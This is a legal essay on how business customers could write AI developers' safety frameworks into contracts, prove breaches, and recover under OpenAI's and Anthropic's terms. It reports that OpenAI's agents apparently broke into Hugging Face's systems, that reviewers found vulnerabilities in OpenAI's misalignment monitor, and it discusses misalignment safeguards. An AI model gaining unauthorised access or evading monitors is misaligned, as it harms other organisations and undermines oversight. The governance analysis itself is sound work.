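Another duty in the same framework applies earlier, requiring additional safeguards during development for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach the Critical level. OpenAI could have cited its new controls as evidence that it was complying.

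Even if OpenAI classified a model as Critical, the parties could still argue about whether it had "specified" the necessary safeguards. The entry in version 2 does not require OpenAI to publish them. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but failing to do so would not be a breach, because it had not promised to.

Anthropic's duty to obtain an outside review depends on whether redactions are significant, meaning that they remove information a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important. That test is objective, but the duty applies only if the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust judges that the redactions meet it. Any one of the four is enough, which makes the duty harder to avoid than one that depends on a single executive.

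OpenAI's commitment to minimise risk sufficiently is the most important of the ten and among the hardest to enforce. The Safety Advisory Group assesses the safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders can reject its recommendation. If they released a model against the group's advice, the customer would have to prove that OpenAI's leaders did not honestly believe the safeguards were good enough. The group's role looks even weaker in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which says only that the company may review its safety determinations with the group.

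Attaching a whole framework can also give the developer the final say on what it means. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". OpenAI's advisory group has the narrower power to decide whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. Parts 5 and 8 of the specimen clause override both powers.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

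On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, days later, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused the company of breaking its *Preparedness Framework* and therefore SB 53. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put in place the safeguards that the framework requires against misalignment, meaning model behaviour that the developer did not intend, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

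The dispute concerns one row of a table in version 2 of the framework. In the safeguards column for a model with High cybersecurity capability, OpenAI lists safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment. That entry does not mention long-range autonomy, a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. In the neighbouring column, on risks, OpenAI explains that models able to bypass its technical controls could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, compromise its ability to track and reduce all other risks.

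OpenAI responded in a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant the safeguards to apply only when a model had both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, and that it would make this clearer in future versions. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts had confirmed this.

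Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor already led public tests of autonomous work. It added that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

Suppose a bank had signed the specimen clause in January 2026, with version 2 as Schedule A and the misalignment safeguard copied word for word into Schedule B. Under part 2, OpenAI would have promised to follow the safeguard, and the neutral expert would have had to decide what it meant.

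OpenAI could first have denied that GPT-5.3-Codex was High. In the system card, it called the classification a precaution and said it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described the model as OpenAI's first that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI also wrote that the classification activated the associated safeguards, and the expert could reasonably have held the company to that statement.

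Both readings of the safeguard have some support. OpenAI could point out that it called the column "guidelines", and that the safeguards exist to reduce the risk in the neighbouring column. If a model has no long-range autonomy, that risk may not arise. The bank could answer that OpenAI wrote limits into the safeguards when it wanted them. For example, it required the protections against misuse only for external deployment, but put no condition about autonomy on the protections against misalignment.

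A different table in the framework helps the bank more. It lists claims that OpenAI might make to show that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm, including "Lack of Autonomous Capability". On that wording, OpenAI has to establish a model's lack of autonomy when it assesses the safeguards, so that does not excuse the company from assessing them.

OpenAI's evidence on that point was mixed. It had no robust test of long-range autonomy and relied on proxies. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, and OpenAI thought the model's performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the security firm Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a separate test of multi-stage attacks.

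OpenAI's explanation of what it had meant would have carried little weight. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. Thomas Drayage* (1968), the Supreme Court of California allowed outside evidence of a contract's meaning if the words can reasonably have that meaning. But California courts disregard intentions that one side kept to itself, and OpenAI published its explanation only after the bank had signed. If the expert still could not decide, the rule that unclear terms are read against the party that drafted them would have favoured the bank.

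The bank therefore had the better reading, though not overwhelmingly so. OpenAI had also conceded much of the next point, writing that its monitoring of internal use of the model, which took place only after the fact, would not be adequate for a formal report on the safeguards for internal deployment. The bank would still have had to show that internal use was "large-scale", which the table does not define. If it succeeded, it could have left the contract without penalty and claimed the 10% credit.

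The note in the system card would not have settled the dispute. If the bank's reading was correct, adding a condition about autonomy would weaken the commitment, so part 3 would require 60 days' notice.

### Restating the commitments as duties

The parties can avoid this kind of dispute by rewriting the commitments when they draw up Schedule B instead of copying them. Each entry should name an event that either happened or didn't. A schedule based on the commitments in the table might include these:

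> 1. The Developer will publish a Risk Report no later than six months after the previous one.
> 2. Before releasing a model, the Developer will record in writing whether the model has reached each capability threshold, and why.
> 3. If the Developer classifies or publicly describes a model as High in cybersecurity, it will complete a written assessment of safeguards against misalignment before more than 200 people use the model inside the company. This duty applies whether or not the model has long-range autonomy.
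> 4. The Developer will not release a model that it has classified as High until its Safety Advisory Group has found in writing that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk.
> 5. If the Developer classifies a model as Critical, it will stop developing that model until it has adopted written safeguards for that level and told the Customer the date it adopted them.

An Anthropic customer could use the first entry, and an OpenAI customer the other four. The third entry would have removed most of the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex, because Altman's description of the model would have triggered it and a head count would have replaced "large-scale". The number 200 is arbitrary, but the parties can dispute it before they sign instead of after a release.

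Security commitments need similar detail. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, suggests that OpenAI should discuss which threats and actors it plans to withstand and which it does not, as Anthropic's policy did. Because Anthropic had given this detail earlier, readers could tell that version 2.2 of its policy excluded more kinds of insider.

This approach preserves only narrow commitments. In the fourth entry, for example, OpenAI's promise to minimise the risk of severe harm becomes a promise that a committee will write down a finding. A developer could comply with the whole schedule and still release a dangerous model.

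Narrow duties can also distort the work they govern. A limit of 200 users, for example, encourages a developer to stop at 199. Anthropic found that testing every three months led its teams to favor frequent evaluations over thorough ones. It now considers a specific list of controls for future models "overly rigid".

The parties could keep one broad standard alongside the narrow duties, because the neutral expert in part 5 would be quicker and better informed than a court. Scott and Triantis's reasoning suggests that a vague term is worth more when enforcing it costs less. The fourth entry could end with this sentence:

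> The finding must be one that a competent evaluator could reasonably have reached on the evidence available to the Group.

The expert could then reject an indefensible finding without deciding how much risk is acceptable. This would catch a committee that ignored its own failed tests, but not one that made a bad judgement on uncertain evidence.

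## How a customer could prove a breach

A duty that names a definite event helps a customer only if the customer can show whether the event happened. Under California law, a party that brings a contract claim normally has to show that each fact the claim depends on is more likely true than not. With a safety framework, nearly all of those facts are internal to the developer. A bank can see when OpenAI releases a model, but not whether the Safety Advisory Group had already written its finding, how many employees were using the model before release, or who was able to copy the weights.

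Aidan Kierans and colleagues argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that developers' lack of transparency about their safety practices makes it hard to verify safety claims and to establish liability when harm occurs. They recommend that developers document the risks they accept and their reasons. They think good records would also reduce a careful developer's exposure to legal claims.

### What outsiders have established from public evidence

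In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects such as testing models for dangerous behaviour, protecting model weights and reporting on safety. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses public evidence to assess whether the companies kept them.

The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taken word for word from the original text. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, using only material the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company earned a point if that material showed it had done what the indicator described. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%.

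Disclosure was poorest on the security of model weights. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, and only Anthropic reported a programme against insider threats. The average was 17% in the paper's abstract and 22.9% in its results section, but only the lower figure fits the paper's company scores. The next-lowest average was 34%, for encouraging outsiders to report vulnerabilities, where half of the companies scored zero.

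A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public proof that the company kept its promise, not that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reason to keep their security details private. A customer who brought a zero to a tribunal would show only that it lacked evidence. High scores also prove little, because the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even when the company's other conduct contradicted it.

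The two scorers also disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, mainly because the commitments were ambiguous and some companies published more detail than others. They read published documents, and no developer's lawyer was arguing for a different reading.

The White House commitments are not safety frameworks. The most detailed list of shortfalls under a framework comes from Anthropic's 2024 review of its own first year. Besides the late tests and the safety buffer it couldn't measure, Anthropic found that it had replaced the tasks its policy specified for testing autonomy. It had also run some tests without basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged the risk minimal in each case. It had recorded in an internal report that these techniques were missing, so a customer would have had little chance of discovering this unaided.

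### What reviewers with inside access have found

The easiest evidence for a customer to get is a developer's published admission, such as OpenAI's statement in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card that its monitoring of internal use would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report. But the developer decides what goes into a system card and issues one only when it releases a model. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover more, including models it uses internally, but the public versions omit some passages.

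An outside reviewer sees far more than a customer does. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it received a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. In a separate review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that the catastrophic risk was very low.

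Anthropic's August Risk Report shows how far the public version of a report can differ from the private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and thought the estimate more likely too high than too low, but said that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

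METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR also thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. METR had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, but its conclusion about the July models still fell short of what a customer would have to prove in a contract dispute.

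The evidence for October was stronger. METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though the true multiple could be nearer 1.3 or 3. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concluded from the report and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold. Five days after METR published its report, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. For a customer, that statement would have been simpler evidence than anything in METR's report.

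A customer would also struggle to test METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose this and identify which conclusions depended on the removed evidence. ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would help others go faster.

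Anthropic has since agreed to better terms for a different arrangement. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. Anthropic can require cuts only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers and model architecture. If METR thinks the cuts are excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing what was cut.

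Dario Amodei described the role of such evaluators as to "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments". A customer would want that verification. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes the description and doubts that METR can fill that role, arguing that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives them. A security consultant in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* also criticized the staffing, saying that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab."

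Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the publication terms, which address part of the complaint. METR also takes no payment for this work, though developers give it access and computing credits, and its 2026 reviews contradicted Anthropic on important points. The objection about authority still stands, because a customer could cite METR's published findings but would have no right to ask METR a question or to stop Anthropic from ending the arrangement.

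Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosafety non-profit that conducts narrow reviews for Anthropic, needs the company's permission, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. OpenAI has promised to bring in evaluators in a similar way to Anthropic. In October, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal system for detecting misaligned behaviour. METR's *Updates* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities. That is useful to a customer whose contract requires such monitoring, but it would not prove a breach if OpenAI had promised only to have a monitoring system.

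### Incident reports, insiders and arbitration

Under SB 53, developers must report the most serious safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovering them. The law exempts these reports from public records requests, so a customer cannot obtain one that way.

An employee may know which test the company skipped. Anthropic has a policy for staff to report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and in March 2026 it published a version that added reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. These reports stay inside the company. SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers or violations to the attorney general, a federal authority or some of their colleagues. It does not protect them for telling a customer, which would probably also break a confidentiality agreement.

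In a court case, the customer could demand documents from the developer and question its staff under oath. OpenAI's standard terms send disputes to arbitration instead and give neither side a right to the other's documents. The arbitrator can decide the case on written submissions or by telephone. California's arbitration statute gives parties to a commercial arbitration the discovery rights of a court case only if their agreement provides for them. How much the developer has to hand over therefore depends on the arbitration provider's rules and the arbitrator.

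Getting evidence from an outside evaluator such as METR would be harder still. In *CVS Health v. Vividus* (2017), a federal appeals court held that the Federal Arbitration Act does not let an arbitrator order a third party to produce documents before a hearing. An arbitrator could summon METR to bring documents to the hearing, but the customer would have to prepare its case without them.

OpenAI's terms also make it risky to file a claim before finding evidence. The party that starts the arbitration pays the filing fees and must also reimburse the other side's fees if the arbitrator finds the claim frivolous. A bank that suspected a breach but had no documents would have to consider that risk, although a claim can fail without being frivolous.

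### Why a security audit answers a different question

Customers already have some audit rights. Under section 5.2 of its Services Agreement, OpenAI will send a customer its most recent independent security audit on written request, at most once a year. The audit covers the design and effectiveness of OpenAI's security policies, procedures and controls for the services it sells. The customer must keep the report confidential.

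OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* also lets a customer carry out an audit or inspection once a year at its own expense, to the extent that data protection law requires it. The inspection must be necessary to confirm that OpenAI is processing the customer's data as agreed. Where the law permits, OpenAI may send a summary of its audit reports instead.

These audits test whether OpenAI protects customers' data. In its Security Measures, OpenAI promises, for example, to encrypt stored data, log requests for access to it and give service credentials only to employees who need them. An auditor could find all these controls working even if OpenAI had released a model without testing it for biological risk. The audits also concern services OpenAI sells, so they need not cover a model that only its researchers use. OpenAI warns in Section 12.3 that even its beta services have not gone through the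 same auditing.

A security audit overlaps little with a safety framework. A control on who can enter the production system may also protect the model weights stored there, but an auditor would not normally check whether it could stop the kind of attacker the framework describes.

The audit is still a useful precedent. OpenAI already pays an independent firm to examine its controls and shares the result with customers in confidence. A developer could commission a similar report on the listed commitments. The report would be stronger evidence than a certificate from one of the developer's own officers, but it would cost more, and auditors do not yet have a settled standard to apply.

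### What the certificate and the expert would change

Part 4 of the specimen clause gives the customer a certificate signed by an officer, so the customer can focus on whether the certificate was true instead of having to reconstruct what the developer did. Some breaches of part 4 can be proved without inside evidence. If the certificate never arrives, the customer can prove that from its own files. If the officer lists an exception, the developer has admitted it.

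American public companies work under a stricter version of this rule. Since 2002, their chief executives and finance chiefs have had to personally certify financial reports, and an officer who knowingly signs a false certificate can be prosecuted. This threat makes officers ask their staff for evidence before signing. An officer under the specimen clause would face less personal risk.

Part 4 has a weakness, however. To show that a plain "yes" was false, the customer still needs evidence of what happened. The parties could reduce the difficulty by adding this:

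> For each listed commitment, the certificate will give the date the Developer last performed it and identify the record that shows this. The officer will sign only after making reasonable enquiries.

Suppose Schedule B requires the Safety Advisory Group to approve a model in writing before release. If the officer dates the approval 3 March and the developer released the model on 1 March, those two dates are enough to prove a breach. If the officer gives a false date, the expert can find out from one document. The reference to reasonable enquiries matters because a developer will probably ask to limit the certificate to what the officer knows. The customer would then have to prove what the officer knew, which would protect an officer who asked no questions.

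Part 5 deals with secrecy. The customer does not need to see the test results if a neutral expert can. Anthropic has already shown METR the private version of a Risk Report, so it would be hard for it to argue that no outsider can safely read one. But part 5 as drafted gives the expert no power to obtain records. It needs another two sentences:

> The Developer will give the expert every record the expert reasonably requests. The expert will give the Customer the decision and the reasons for it, leaving out confidential details.

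The customer would then have to trust the expert, much as readers of METR's redacted report have to trust METR, though it would have helped choose the expert. Finding one could be difficult, because few people can evaluate a frontier model, and many of them have worked for a developer or depend on developers for access. METR's embedded staff would be a poor choice for a dispute with Anthropic, since they work under confidentiality agreements and Anthropic controls their access.

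### Moving the burden of proof

The parties could also agree that the developer must prove its compliance. California courts have sometimes shifted the burden themselves. In *Wolf v. Superior Court* (2003), the author of the novel behind the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit* claimed that Disney had underpaid his share of its revenue. The California Court of Appeal held that Disney owed him no special duty of loyalty, but said that the burden of proof should shift when the essential financial records are under the defendant's exclusive control. The reasoning fits a developer's test records well. But the court was discussing profit-sharing contracts, and a customer should not rely on an arbitrator to extend it. A clause could read:

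> If the Customer presents credible evidence that the Developer did not keep a listed commitment, the Developer must prove that it did. A published finding by an evaluator with access to the Developer's records counts as credible evidence. If the Developer withholds a relevant record, the expert may presume that the record would have helped the Customer.

Requiring credible evidence protects the developer from repeated, unsupported allegations of breach. The second sentence also lets customers use METR's work without calling anyone from METR as a witness.

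The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is evenly balanced, as it was for Anthropic's July models. The estimate was just below two, and an outside reviewer thought it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold for AI research. If Schedule B had contained a duty that began at that threshold, whatever Anthropic concluded, a customer would probably have failed to prove that the duty had begun. If Anthropic had borne the burden, it might well have failed to prove that it had not.

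That result would be hard on Anthropic, which would have lost partly because it wrote honestly about its uncertainty in a private report. Its staff would learn to write less. The burden of proof should therefore shift to the developer only for commitments that leave a record, such as running a test or writing an assessment before release, because a developer that has kept them can easily prove it. Whether a model has crossed a threshold is a judgement on uncertain evidence, so the customer should have to show that the judgement was dishonest or unreasonable.

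### The Hugging Face incident by date

Suppose a bank had signed the specimen clause, with the restated commitments from the previous section in Schedule B, in January 2026, six months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

| Date | What had come out, and from whom | What the bank could have proved |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | Nothing about OpenAI |
| Late July | OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack | After OpenAI acknowledged this, that the attack had happened and whose agents were responsible |
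| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published reports | The scale of the attack and much of what the agents did, but not necessarily a breach |

On 16 July the bank would have had no reason to connect the attack with its contract, but OpenAI's finding on 20 July would have given it one. Even then, the bank would have had to find a commitment that OpenAI had failed to keep, because Schedule B does not include a promise that OpenAI's agents will never break into another company. The bank could have asked whether OpenAI had completed the written assessment of safeguards against misalignment, but it could not have answered that question itself.

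The August reports gave much more detail. METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Its investigation, which its *Featured Research* dates to 26 August, examined the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration rather than OpenAI's compliance with its framework. The bank could have offered the report as credible evidence that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate, and perhaps shifted the burden of proof to OpenAI. OpenAI might then have won by producing a written assessment, because the entry requires an assessment but not a correct one.

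OpenAI might not have needed an entry, because one is required only when more than 200 people use a model inside the company, and a handful of staff can run 1,200 agents. The parties should count agents as well as people.

The annual certificate would not have helped that summer, since the first one was not due until January 2027. The duty to report departures promptly could have worked sooner, but only if OpenAI had decided that it had departed from a listed commitment. After the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a customer should not expect a developer to reach that conclusion quickly. A better trigger is an event that the developer can't interpret away:

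> The Developer will notify the Customer within 72 hours of finding that one of its models has probably gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, whether or not this breaches a listed commitment.

With that sentence in the contract, OpenAI would have had to notify the bank by 23 July, more than a month before the reports came out. If it had not, the bank could have proved the breach by citing the date in OpenAI's account of the incident and searching its own inbox for the notice.

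## What a customer could recover

A customer that proves a breach may still recover very little, because contract damages compensate a party for its own loss, and a breach of a safety framework mostly endangers other people. If a developer skips a test for biological risk, a bank that bought the model still gets the same answers at the same speed. Under California's Civil Code, the loss must be clearly ascertainable, and a party that suffered no appreciable harm gets only nominal damages, a token sum.

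In *Jacob & Youngs v. Kent* (1921), a builder had promised to use one brand of pipe in a country house but mistakenly installed other brands of the same quality. The owner wanted the pipe replaced, which would have meant demolishing finished walls. New York's highest court held that his loss was the difference the substitution made to the house's value, which was nominal or nothing. A developer would likewise argue that an untested model that works is worth as much to the bank as a tested one.

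The bank could answer that the breach cost it money. It might have hired its own testers, sent the purchase back to its risk committee and prepared a second supplier. But these costs are small compared with the fees, and the developer would argue that the bank chose to spend the money.

### How the standard terms narrow a claim

The table compares OpenAI's agreement of May 2025 with Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* as they stood in November 2026.

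| Term | OpenAI | Anthropic | Effect on a framework claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability cap | Fees paid in the 12 months before the event, except for gross negligence, wilful misconduct and indemnities | Fees paid in the previous 12 months, except for indemnities | Small in most cases, because the provable loss is well below the cap |
| Indirect losses | Excluded, including lost profits | Excluded, including lost profits and the cost of a substitute service | Removes most of the larger losses |
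| Cure period | 30 days after written notice | 30 days after written notice | Lets the developer do late what it should have done earlier |
| Disputes | Private arbitration after up to 60 days of talks | Private arbitration after 45 days of talks, but courts may still grant equitable relief | Slow, and the result helps nobody else |
| Class claims | Barred | Waived | Each customer must bring its own claim |
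| Leaving early | Unpaid minimum spend falls due unless the customer leaves for cause | Customer may leave at any time | Leaving is expensive only for a customer with a minimum spend |

OpenAI's current terms, which ConductAtlas captured in August 2026, still exclude indirect damages and make fees non-refundable. ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* records that they also still make exceptions to the cap, as do those of most companies it tracks.

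The exclusion of indirect losses matters most when a breach harms the customer. Suppose a developer quietly turns off a filter it had promised to keep, criminals misuse a bank's chatbot as a result, and the bank loses business. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms both exclude lost profits. If the bank moves to a more expensive supplier, it could claim the difference in price from OpenAI as a direct loss, but Anthropic's terms exclude that too.

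The cap is less important, though its timing can disadvantage a customer. OpenAI bases it on the fees paid before the event that caused the liability, which may happen long before anyone discovers the breach. If a customer has paid $500,000 a month for four months when the developer skips a test, the cap is $2 million, even if the customer learns of the omission ten months later. If the developer skipped the test in the first month, the cap would be $500,000, which is less than the 10% credit in part 6 of the specimen clause. Part 6 should therefore state that refunds and credits fall outside the cap.

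OpenAI's agreement has an exception to its bar on class claims. If at least 25 customers with the same or similar lawyers file similar claims within 90 days of each other, the arbitration provider groups them into batches of up to 50. One arbitrator hears each batch, at one hearing and for one set of fees. A hundred customers could share the cost of two batches, but the two arbitrators might reach different decisions.

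Outside a batch, a second customer would have to prove again that the developer missed the same test. In *Vandenberg v. Superior Court* (1999), the Supreme Court of California held that outsiders cannot rely on the findings in a private arbitration award unless the parties to the arbitration agreed to allow it.

People outside the contract would probably have no rights under it even if OpenAI's agreement did not deny them. In *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), the Supreme Court of California refused to let an employee enforce her employer's contract with a payroll company, because benefiting employees was not a motivating purpose of the parties. A safety clause would more plausibly be meant to benefit outsiders, but OpenAI's express denial would still defeat their claim. Only the customer could therefore sue for breach of contract, and it usually has no loss to recover because the harm falls on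 others.

### Whether a late test cures the breach

Under both companies' terms, a customer can end the contract for a material breach only if the developer fails to cure it within 30 days of receiving notice. The outcome of most claims based on a safety framework would depend on two arguments about that wording.

The developer would first argue that the breach was not material. On that question, American courts often consult the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute. One factor it lists is how much of the expected benefit the injured party lost, and a bank whose service kept working normally lost little. Another is whether money could adequately compensate the injured party. Here it could not, which favours the bank.

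The developer would then run the missing test and say it had cured the breach. The English case *Schuler v. Wickman* (1973) supports that argument. A distributor had promised to visit six car manufacturers every week but missed many visits, and the agreement allowed termination for a material breach that the distributor did not remedy within 60 days. In the House of Lords, Lord Reid thought "remedy" most naturally meant putting matters right for the future. The decision does not bind an arbitrator in California, but a developer could use its reasoning to argue that running a skipped test on day 29 cures the breach, even though the public was exposed to an untested model in the meantime.

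Some breaches couldn't be fixed within the 30-day period, and others, such as an unauthorised break-in at another company, can't be undone. METR spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's automated research, so a developer that had skipped a similar outside review couldn't complete one in time.

Part 6 gives the developer no time to cure a breach. That is harsh for a report published ten days late, and a developer would reasonably object. The parties could allow 30 days to cure breaches of duties to publish or report, and none for duties the developer must perform before releasing a model, since a test done after release is too late to serve its purpose.

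### Whether a deliberate breach escapes the cap

Under OpenAI's agreement, neither the cap nor the exclusion of indirect losses applies to "willful misconduct". That exception probably doesn't cover every deliberate breach, and it may not cover a developer that skips a promised test to beat a competitor. In *Metropolitan Life v. Noble Lowndes* (1994), a software supplier abandoned a contract that was losing it money, and the customer relied on an exception for "willful acts". New York's highest court held that the exception required truly harmful, blameworthy conduct, and that breaking a contract out of economic self-interest was not enough. An arbitrator applying California law could follow that reasoning, and rushing a release for commercial advantage looks much like economic self-interest.

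Anthropic's terms have no such exception, so a customer would have to rely on section 1668 of California's Civil Code, which stops a party from contracting out of responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury to others. The Supreme Court of California applied it in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), where a sauce company accused its manufacturer of trying to take its main customer. The court held that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury, but that parties may limit liability for a breach of contract that violates no duty independent of the contract.

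The annual certificate in part 4 could supply that independent duty. In *Robinson Helicopter v. Dana* (2004), a supplier changed how it made clutches for helicopters and kept certifying that they met the customer's specification. A jury awarded the customer about $1.5 million in compensation and $6 million in punitive damages, and the Supreme Court of California held that the customer could sue for fraud as well as breach of contract. A developer whose officer knowingly signed a false certificate would risk the same kind of claim. But the court limited its holding to false statements that exposed the customer to liability for injuries. A bank would have to show a similar exposure and a loss from relying on the certificate.

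### Credits and the rule against penalties

A fixed credit spares the customer from having to prove a loss, but California courts will not enforce it if it is a penalty. Under section 1671 of the Civil Code, a sum agreed in advance in a business contract is valid unless the party resisting it shows that it was unreasonable when the parties signed. The sum must bear a reasonable relationship to the range of losses the parties could have anticipated. In *Ridgley v. Topa Thrift & Loan* (1998), a lender charged six months' interest for early repayment but waived the charge for borrowers who had always paid on time. The Supreme Court of California treated the charge as a penalty for late payment, despite its label, and refused to enforce it.

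That is awkward for a breach that usually causes no loss. A developer could say that 10% of annual fees exists only to frighten it. Calling the credit a price reduction would not save it if an arbitrator looked at the substance, as the court did in *Ridgley*. The customer's best protection is an honest estimate in the contract itself:

> The parties estimate that a breach would cost the Customer between $400,000 and $900,000 in retesting, internal review and preparing a second supplier. They expect that the Customer could not easily prove the exact cost. The credit is their estimate of that cost.

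The figures would have to come from the customer's actual budget for such work. No bank could honestly justify a credit of 50% of annual fees as an estimate of its own costs, even though a credit that large might deter the developer more.

Part 6 has another gap. A credit normally reduces a future invoice, so it doesn't help a customer that has left. The clause should require payment in cash if the contract ends.

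### An order to perform

If money can't repair the harm, the natural remedy is a court order requiring the developer to do what it promised. Courts are more willing to make such an order when damages are inadequate, and a customer with a nominal loss meets that condition easily. But courts hesitate when they would have to keep supervising compliance. In *Co-operative Insurance v. Argyll Stores* (1997), a supermarket chain closed a loss-making store it had promised to keep open until 2014. The House of Lords refused to order it to reopen, partly because the parties might return to court repeatedly over whether it was running the store properly.

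Lord Hoffmann distinguished an order to carry on an activity from an order to achieve a result. A court need only check a result once. "Follow the safety framework" is an activity, and a judge would have to supervise a research laboratory to enforce it. "Publish the overdue Risk Report" and "complete the written assessment" are results. Most of the restated commitments in Schedule B require results, so they would also be easier to enforce by order.

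Arbitrators have more freedom than judges in choosing remedies. In *Advanced Micro Devices v. Intel* (1994), an arbitrator found that Intel had broken a technology-sharing agreement and gave AMD a permanent, royalty-free licence to Intel technology in one of AMD's chips. The Supreme Court of California upheld the award, holding that an arbitrator's remedy need only be rationally related to the contract and the breach. An arbitrator could therefore order an outside review of a model that the developer had released without one.

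The main obstacle to stopping a release is delay, because informal talks come before an arbitration. OpenAI's agreement lets a party go straight to court for an injunction only over misuse of the services or infringement of intellectual property, which mostly protects OpenAI. Anthropic's terms let both parties seek equitable relief, so its customer could ask a court to stop a release. But few judges would hold back a product worth billions at the request of one customer that had lost nothing itself.

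### Telling other customers and the public

A finding of breach is worth more if other people learn of it. The publicity section of Anthropic's terms does not ban public statements about the agreement, as OpenAI's terms do, though a customer still couldn't reveal confidential information. The parties could add a duty for the developer:

> If the expert finds a breach, the Developer will within 30 days publish which commitment it broke, when, and what it has done to fix the breach. It will tell every customer that holds the same promise and will accept the finding in any claims those customers bring.

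The last sentence removes the obstacle in *Vandenberg*, because the developer agrees in advance that others may rely on the result. It also makes a mistaken decision more expensive for the developer. If a hundred customers each held a credit of $600,000, one expert's error would cost the developer $60 million, so the developer could reasonably ask for a panel of three experts or a right of appeal.

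Of the remedies for a breach, public notice is the one that helps the people the framework protects, because they would learn that a safeguard had failed. An attorney general who read the notice could also question the developer.

### A three-year contract after 14 months

Suppose a customer commits to a minimum spend of $500,000 a month for 36 months, or $18 million, and a breach comes to light after month 14. The customer has paid $7 million, and $11 million remains. The table assumes OpenAI's standard terms and monthly payment.

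| How the customer leaves | Remaining spend it owes | Credit | Total cost for 14 months of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard terms, without proving cause | $11 million, at once | None | $18 million |
| Standard terms, after an uncured material breach | None | None | $7 million, less any loss it can prove |
| Part 6, after the developer weakens a commitment with notice | None | None | $7 million |
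| Part 6, after a breach | None | $600,000 | $6.4 million |

Under the standard terms, the whole $11 million depends on whether the breach was material and whether a late test cured it. A customer that thinks it has a 40% chance of winning those arguments faces an expected bill of $6.6 million for leaving, so it will probably stay. Part 6 removes both arguments.

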